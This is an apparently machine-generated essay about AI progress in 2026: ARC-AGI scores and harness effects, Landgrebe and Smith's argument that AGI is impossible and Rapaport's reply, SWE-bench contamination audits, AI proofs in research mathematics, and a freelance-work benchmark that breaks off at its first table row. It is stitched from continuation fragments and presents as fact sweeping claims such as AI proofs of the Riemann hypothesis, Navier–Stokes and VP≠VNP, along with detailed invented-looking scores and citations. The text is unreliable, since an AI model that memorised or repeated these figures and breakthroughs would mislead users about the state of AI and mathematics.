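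The foundation attributes o3's performance to its lengthy reasoning before answering. In its view, an LLM that answers immediately can only retrieve and combine patterns from its training data, which is useless when a puzzle follows a rule that was not in that data. A model that reasons can test ideas on the puzzle itself. Chollet had long argued that making LLMs larger would not produce this ability, and the foundation considers o3 the first model to show it.

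ARC-AGI-2 briefly restored the gap. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for the released version of o3 in May 2025. The table shows later results. It has two columns for ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation now tests models in two ways, one of which includes an adapter that lets a model use its developer's own memory features.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
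|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

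Most of the 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the setup. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score, because it is far above the others. On the standard setup, Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gave 81.2% in December.

These scores were soon out of date. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high on the same setup.

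### What the test setup contributes

GPT-6 Astra's two scores are 37 points apart, although the games and the model are the same. The two tests used different harnesses (the software that passes information between the model and the game).

The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. After each action, the setup discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes in its reply. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages.

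In July OpenAI ran the games with two features available to all its customers. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, condensed the history as it grew instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output.

These features involve no knowledge of the games. Other setups do, and the foundation found that their benefits do not carry over to other games. It had hired researchers to build software around Claude Opus 4.6 using three of the public games, and then tested that software on the rest. A setup from Duke University raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the score was 0% with or without it. Such a setup contains some of its designers' solutions, so a high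 score partly reflects their work.

Most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% in July and Astra's 99.9% must come from the model, because Sol had much the same two features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in attributing Astra's score to the software. The setup still matters a great deal, and not only for OpenAI's models. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without.

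Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory is the bottleneck. With the adapter, the score varied little with effort, from 96.7% with reasoning switched off to 99.9% on the high setting. On the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, possibly because a model without private reasoning works through the puzzle in its visible reply, which the standard setup keeps.

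The adapter score is the better guide to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because people who play the games do not forget their reasoning after every move. The standard score also tests how well a model writes notes that let it continue without any other memory. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies.

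### Evidence that models learn new rules

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra built compact models of each game in its own shorthand. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and which control changed each one, then wrote a plan as a sequence of changes. In another setup, where it could write programs, it started a maze game with a program that found routes. It then added one for combat and one for patrol movements, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

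With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that machines would still need far more exploration than people even after they began to win. It now finds that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

This weakens the claim that machines fail whenever a case differs from their training. KataGo, the Go program that amateurs learned to beat, kept losing to the same strategy because its network was frozen. Astra's network is also frozen while it plays, but the model can write notes on what it discovers and use them in its next move. What it learns lasts only as long as those notes, so it does not learn continually as an employee does.

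Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic, was impressed. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated to see an OpenAI product build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games cannot settle that question, because they are deterministic, have fixed goals and take place on a small grid.

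Researchers give different explanations for what held earlier models back. In spring 2026 the foundation examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their scores of below 1% to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning, since an LLM receives the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation had rejected that explanation at launch, because Opus 4.6 could read the same numbers well enough to win once it had the right strategy. OpenAI's July result points to lost memory as another cause. All three explanations could be partly right, and a model that overcame only one of these problems might still have scored close to zero.

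### Puzzles as training targets

Chollet's argument about buying skill also applies to his own tests. The foundation describes how a company could train a model to score well on them. The model invents and solves new puzzles in the ARC style, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a private test contains little that is new to the model, even if it has never seen the questions. This is harder to detect than ordinary contamination, where the test questions are in the training data.

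The foundation believes that this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given a grid of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that. OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 behind the 2024 breakthrough on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which Chollet had published for training.

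Results from the two tests suggest that skill at ARC-AGI-2 does not carry over very far. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% in October. Training on static puzzles could explain the gap, but so could the greater difficulty of exploring a game, particularly if both models were tested on the standard setup.

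Very small systems can also solve a fair number of the puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards, that reached 35.7% on a public leaderboard. None of these systems can hold a conversation, so a moderate score, like skill at chess, does not show that a system is general. By Chollet's formula, though, the small networks may deserve more credit than an LLM with the same score, because they learned from so little data.

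ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for. Its public games are few and unlike the private ones, and the official leaderboard is meant for models not specially prepared for the test. But the foundation cannot inspect a company's training data, and a company could generate thousands of similar games. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months came from training on such games. This training would make Astra's result less surprising, though Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each private game.

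### Cost, actions and earlier experience

Machines and people still differ in cost. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. By that comparison, Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person who solved it.

This gap looks temporary. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's 2026 competition that ran a freely available Chinese model on one graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. It scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 with four smaller cards. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs for each game, and did not train on the test games. Frieder credits many design choices rather than any single one. Because the system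 was built for these tests, its scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but they show that playing the games well need not be expensive.

People no longer have the advantage in number of actions that they had in March. But the action count measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires. It includes the experience a player gains inside a game and leaves out everything learned beforehand. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, though far less text. The count leaves out calculation too, so a model that has worked out the rules can try thousands of moves in its own simulation without penalty. Astra's result shows that it learns a new game quickly given what it already knows. Whether it would look intelligent by the full 2019 definition depends on how much of its training was relevant, which nobody has measured.

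### Chollet's current position and the next test

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March, Chollet argued that an AGI should need no special help with a new task, since ordinary people, The Decoder reports him reasoning, manage without instructions or tools. In July, after OpenAI published its results, he accepted that settings are fair if a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for the test. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

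Chollet also reviewed the foundation's September post on Astra before publication. In it, the foundation calls the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

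The foundation set out its wider view of LLMs in the March paper, which argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they already have enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly. Outside those fields, according to the paper, they still depend on people, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowing the field in the same way. Astra's success fits the second condition, since a game shows clearly when a player has completed a level. It is harder to reconcile with the first, because the private games were meant to require almost no prior knowledge. The paper also said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, and the foundation has now turned to that claim.

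A successor, ARC-AGI-4, is in development. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and to test what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. It will be difficult to score because designers can't specify a really new idea in advance, as they could the correct answer or winning state in every ARC test so far.

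## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that open-ended situations cannot be modelled

Every ARC game takes place in a small world with fixed rules. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that real life is not like that, and that this makes AGI impossible rather than distant. They made the case in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and an October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defends it against recent progress. They try to show from mathematics that any program must fail, whereas other skeptics point to the failures of particular programs.

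### The argument in four steps

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a person living in a natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that one stretch of their history is not a fair sample of everything they might do.
3. A program that learns from examples is reliable only if the situations it meets later follow the same distribution as the examples.
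4. No program can therefore acquire general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A computer is a logic system, however complicated. A complex system, such as an animal or a market, exchanges energy and material with its surroundings, and its parts and their interactions change over time.

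A computer runs an algorithm, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith therefore argue that if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, a faster computer will not reproduce what the system does.

### What ergodic means

Suppose one person rolls a die 6,000 times, and 6,000 other people roll a die once each. Both averages will be close to 3.5. A process is ergodic if a single history, followed for long enough, always gives the same average as all the possible histories taken together. As a formula,

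lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Here X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t. The left side is its average over one history as the history's length, T, grows without limit. The right side, E[X], is the mean across all possible histories. If the two sides differ, or the left side does not converge, the process is non-ergodic for that quantity. What an observer sees then depends on which history they are in.

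### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin toss. The mean multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round.

A player who starts with $100 and plays two rounds has four equally likely results.

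| Rounds | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $225 |
| Win, lose | $90 |
| Lose, win | $90 |
| Lose, lose | $36 |

The mean is $110.25, which is 5% growth in each of two rounds, but three of the four results are losses. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical multiplier per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

After 100 rounds the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The median player has won 50 rounds and lost 50, and is left with 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent of the stake. About 14% of players finish ahead, and only about 1% do as well as the mean, because a few enormous fortunes pull it up.

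The gamble shows that an average over many cases can badly mislead someone who has to live through one of them, but not that a non-ergodic process is impossible to model. A coin and two multipliers describe this one completely, and a program given data from a few hundred rounds could estimate the odds and advise people not to play. A simpler non-ergodic process is tossing a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Nobody knows which before the first toss, but after it anyone can predict the rest.

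Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. Their argument therefore depends on real life being irregular in a way that prevents learning. That is a much stronger claim than non-ergodicity, and step 2 does not establish it.

### How a changed distribution removes the guarantee

Step 3 comes from the theory of machine learning. Developers train a program by adjusting it until its average error on the training examples is small. For n examples, this average, called the empirical risk, is

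R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the program, each x is an input, each y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the program's answer and the right one. Users care about the true risk, which is the expected penalty on cases the program has yet to meet:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where x and y come from a distribution D

If the examples also came from D, and there are enough of them, the first number is normally a good guide to the second. Developers check this on examples kept out of training. But if the examples came from one distribution, D₀, and the program has to work in another, D₁, the first formula estimates the error under D₀, while the user needs the error under D₁. Nothing in the theory implies that the two errors are close.

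A program that identifies mushrooms from photographs might misidentify 1% of photographs of common species and 40% of photographs of rare ones. If 90% of the training photographs show common species, its error rate on photographs with the same mix is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. In a forest where half the mushrooms are rare, the rate rises to 20.5%. In a forest where every species is missing from the training photographs, the training results set no limit on the error rate.

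Landgrebe and Smith believe that people constantly create and deal with new kinds of situations, and that nobody can take an adequate sample of them. In their view, a deployed system will therefore always face some situations that its training left out. The Go program KataGo's defeats by the ring attack are a small example of the failures that can result.

### From "no guarantee" to "cannot"

The mathematics of step 3 is standard, but a program can succeed without a guarantee that it will. The mushroom program might do well in the third forest if the new species resemble the old ones. GPT-6 Astra had no guarantee of winning the unfamiliar private games of ARC-AGI-3, but it won nearly all of them. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that such games are logic systems, though Astra still had to work out rules that nobody had given it.

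A program can also learn a method for handling the unfamiliar, as Astra did when it tested guesses about each game. Coffee machines differ from kitchen to kitchen, but the method for working out a strange one (pressing something, watching what happens, trying again) stays much the same. Situations can vary a great deal as long as the method remains useful.

People also learn from a limited past. Nobody's childhood is a fair sample of the rest of their life, so the formulas give people no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people cope anyway, and say the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence. They are strict materialists, so they do not think the brain needs anything non-physical to do this.

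This leaves a gap in the argument. If brains are physical and can cope with open-ended situations, then coping is physically possible, and Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why no program could do it. Steps 2 and 3 can't explain this, because brains face the same changing world with similarly limited experience. Landgrebe and Smith must also claim that brains cope by a process nobody will ever be able to describe or reproduce. Some theorists of life try to support that claim with a related argument, that organisms live in a "large world" whose possibilities no one can list in advance.

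The philosopher Jonathan Simon also doubts that people cope as well as the argument requires. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), he points out that nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so travellers pack both suncream and an umbrella. People do not cope if coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the weather, and if it means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer may be able to do it too. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they made the argument in the form Simon criticises, but his question about what coping means is still a good one for anyone who says that machines cannot handle what people can.

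### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university in Buffalo, answered the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He finds that the book also assumes, beyond the four steps, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Without that premise, the brain's complexity would not matter much, because engineers might build intelligence some other way.

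Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. A program simulates a person if it gets the same results by any method, and emulates the person if it also goes through the same steps. He argues that most AI researchers need only simulation. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that people still do not understand feathers but can fly. Deep Blue is a narrow example, since it beat Kasparov at chess without modelling how he thinks.

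Even a program that did resemble a brain would only have to behave as brains generally do, not predict what any particular brain will do. Simon compares this with modelling hurricanes. Forecasters cannot say days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can generate a model hurricane that behaves as real ones do.

Rapaport's other main objection is to the word "impossible". Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. This is a logical impossibility, so no future discovery can overturn it. Landgrebe and Smith mention Turing's result as an example of what they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They argue instead that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model". Better models would require a revolution in mathematics, and they cite the physicists Richard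 Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue against expecting one. Rapaport replies that early humans could not have imagined calculus either, and that Feynman and Heisenberg could be wrong about what others will invent.

He also thinks the book holds models to too high a standard. Every model leaves things out, and a person who tried to take everything into account would be unable to act. One of the book's examples of failure is a machine that gives a routine answer to an urgent cry for help, but people under pressure do that too.

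Landgrebe and Smith say that Rapaport misread them. They say they never required a perfect copy, and they think nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. But they accept that partial models exist. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. A three-day forecast is partial but still very useful. The dispute is therefore about how good a partial model must be for a given job, which has to be settled by trying.

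Rapaport's reply succeeds against the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, but it does not show that anyone will build AGI soon or that today's methods will be enough. In 2023 he doubted that statistical learning alone could achieve AGI, and wanted to combine it with explicit reasoning about common sense.

### Two theoretical arguments for AGI

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical arguments that AGI must be possible. The first starts from a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over any bounded range of inputs. Its conclusion is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network can represent it.

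They raise three objections. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on limited data will find it. It covers only a bounded range of inputs, whereas the natural world is open. And it assumes a fixed function to approximate, while real situations keep changing.

The first objection is correct and important, because citing the theorem is not enough to prove AGI possible. The other two are weaker. A person takes in a limited amount of information in a lifetime, so the number of possible inputs is huge but bounded. The input can also include everything that has happened so far, so a fixed function can give different answers as circumstances change. A doctor can likewise apply the same medical knowledge to a patient whose symptoms change from day to day.

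The second argument comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a physical system, so such a computer could simulate one, and presumably its intelligence too.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the exact equation for a brain and the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. This is a good objection to treating the principle as a plan for building AGI, but most AI companies are not trying to copy a brain particle by particle.

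Landgrebe and Smith finally reply that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not predict it either. If the simulation received the same kind of information from the world and could act on it, it should cope about as well as that person.

Later in the paper they concede that their thesis is compatible with a brain's being simulable in principle, since it concerns the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This brings them close to Rapaport's description of their position as a claim about what people can find out. They may be right that nobody will ever find the models, but that is a forecast about research, so evidence of progress counts against it as it could not against a theorem.

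### Contamination and the SWE-bench audits

Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of the rising test scores that seem to show progress are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a programming test. Each problem comes from a real project with public code. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

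OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, as Landgrebe and Smith report. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

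The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems and comes to about 82 of the full 500. Such flaws also make models look worse than they are because the tests reject good work.

Contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact change that fixed one bug. The models had evidently seen at least some of the answers in training.

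Later scores make this look like a serious problem. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, according to R&D World (2026). Even if it solved all 418 other problems, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Memorisation would explain this, though a strong model might also guess what a project's programmers would have called a function.

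### SWE-bench Pro at release and now

Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that the company Scale AI designed to resist contamination. They say it used private commercial code and that leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% on the older test. They attribute some of the gap to harder problems.

The original paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), describes 1,865 problems, 276 of them from private companies' code. The 23% came from a separate set of 731 public problems, taken from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. The runs were limited to 50 turns and $2 per problem. Without the spending limit, GPT-5's score on the same problems rose from 25.9% to 41.8%, so the budget accounted for a good part of the gap that Landgrebe and Smith call striking.

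The results on the private problems support Landgrebe and Smith's argument better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private one. The lower score could mean that the model had seen some of the public code before, or that the companies' code was harder to work with.

Scores on the public problems have since risen a long way.

| Model | Conditions | Score on the public set |
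|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting (2025) | $2 limit | 25.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting (2025) | No spending limit | 41.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Reported by its developer | 80.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (leader in November 2026) | Scale's standard setup | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) | Reported by its developer | 89.9% |

The 61.5% is the top score on Scale Labs' own leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, which does not list the newest Claude models. Morph (2026), a software vendor, collected the 89.9% from developers' reports. The two figures therefore differ in both the model and the test setup, and comparing them does not show how much of the gap is due to each.

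SWE-bench Pro has many of the same faults as the older test. OpenAI recommended it in February but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken. Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, and others raise them by accepting incomplete ones.

### How much of the progress is memory

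Contamination is real but probably does not account for most of the improvement. Anthropic screened Claude Opus 4.7's answers for signs of memorisation and reported that the model's lead over the previous version remained when the company excluded the suspect problems. The blogger ddxgz reasonably objects that Anthropic did not publish the score without those problems.

A better check is to write new problems. DeepSWE does this for real software projects. People wrote its problems and tests specially, so models have no existing solutions to remember. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the DeepSWE problems, compared with 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, compared with 69.2%. The tests differ in too many respects for an exact comparison, but models that relied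 mainly on remembered answers would have done far worse on the new problems.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the audits' evidence of faulty tests weakens the case for general intelligence in machines but does not show that it is impossible. They predict that if testers keep renewing their problems and withhold them from training, the results will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material.

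DeepSWE and the private ARC games are evidence against that prediction, and AI proofs of previously unsolved mathematical problems are stronger evidence. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that programs, games and proofs all follow exact rules, and that they were talking about open-ended situations. That answer would protect their thesis but narrow it considerably, since much valuable work consists of writing programs and solving well-defined problems. Their prediction would then apply to work where the goal is unclear at the start, other people keep changing what they want, and no hidden test can check whether the result is right.

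## How AI does at research mathematics and at ordinary paid work

In 2026 AI did far better at research mathematics than at most paid work. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models merely repeat their training material, because that material can't contain answers nobody knew. Paid work is a different kind of test, because clients often describe what they want only vaguely, and no program can check whether they will be satisfied.

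### Waves that focus only briefly

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. Suppose a wave starts as a thin spherical shell of radius 1 and thickness 0.01, and shrinks towards its centre. When it arrives it is about 100 times as strong as when it started, but it stays that concentrated for only about a hundredth of the journey. At a random moment, it would probably be much weaker. The conjecture is, roughly, that extreme focusing is always brief, however the waves are arranged.

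OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. According to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation that was not part of the original problem.

The result also settles two other famous problems, because mathematicians already knew they follow from local smoothing. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns shapes that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must have the full dimension of the space around it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

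People supplied the question, the links to the other problems and decades of partial results, including a 2019 proof of local smoothing in two dimensions. Once OpenAI had its proof, it brought in outside experts to discuss how to work with mathematicians on the result.

### A sum with no shortcut

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved within four hours of each other Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different. The best-known example involves two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number.

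Choose one number from each row of the table, never using a column twice, and multiply the chosen numbers together. Do this for every possible choice and add up the products. The total is called the permanent. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them instead of adding them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9:

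determinant = 1 × (45 − 48) − 2 × (36 − 42) + 3 × (32 − 35) = 0

permanent = 1 × (45 + 48) + 2 × (36 + 42) + 3 × (32 + 35) = 450

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. Because of the minus signs, a standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. With the best known method that uses only addition and multiplication, the work keeps doubling as the table grows, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains.

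VP contains, roughly, the formulas that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. VNP also contains formulas that add up an enormous number of terms, like the permanent. The proofs show that the permanent is outside VP, however the additions and multiplications are arranged. For a table with m rows, the best earlier result was that the permanent needs at least about m² × log m steps, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The new bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of m, such as m³ or m¹⁰⁰.

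This does not settle the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Ordinary computers can manipulate the individual bits of a number, and a shortcut that does so might still exist.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports Anthropic's account that an internal research version of Claude discovered its proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. The companies have described what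 their models produced more fully than how the models searched for it.

### What a Lean check establishes

In a Lean proof, every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. This makes a gap in the reasoning extremely unlikely, even in a proof too long for anyone to read.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people had in mind. If someone accidentally defined a circuit so that it could not reuse intermediate results, Lean would accept a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are far shorter than the proof.

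A Lean check also covers only what someone has translated into Lean. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the accompanying papers argue there are infinitely many.

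Other results of 2026 include an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

The Navier–Stokes result raised a question about contamination. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had published Lean-checked proofs of related problems. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a discussion thread that a LessWrong user began in 2024, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. A promising approach can leak into training data before anyone has found the finished answer. That possibility is a reason for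 caution about how original a particular proof is, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a whole year of results in different fields.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

A skeptic can accept all these proofs and still call the models narrow. Mathematics has exact questions, reliable ways to check answers and an endless supply of practice problems. These conditions suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. AlphaZero learned chess under much the same conditions.

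The philosopher Toby Ord adds that mathematics is more than proof. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes him as finding "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that the models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both points are fair, since most professional mathematicians never open up a new field, but those who do have a lasting influence on what others work on. People also still have to make sense of what AI produces. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described mathematicians racing to simplify AI proofs.

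Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, has lost patience with this kind of reply. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Now, he says, people claim that nobody ever doubted AI could do whatever it has just done, and name something else that would change their minds. His complaint applies to anyone who treated mathematics as the test and then dropped it, but not to skeptics who said in advance that AI would solve checkable problems first and do ordinary jobs later. Their claim has to be tested on ordinary jobs.

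### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. People typically took 11.5 hours to finish each one. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

An AI agent gets the client's description and files, and has to deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare it with what a professional produced and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. These are the results in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026):

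| System | When reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
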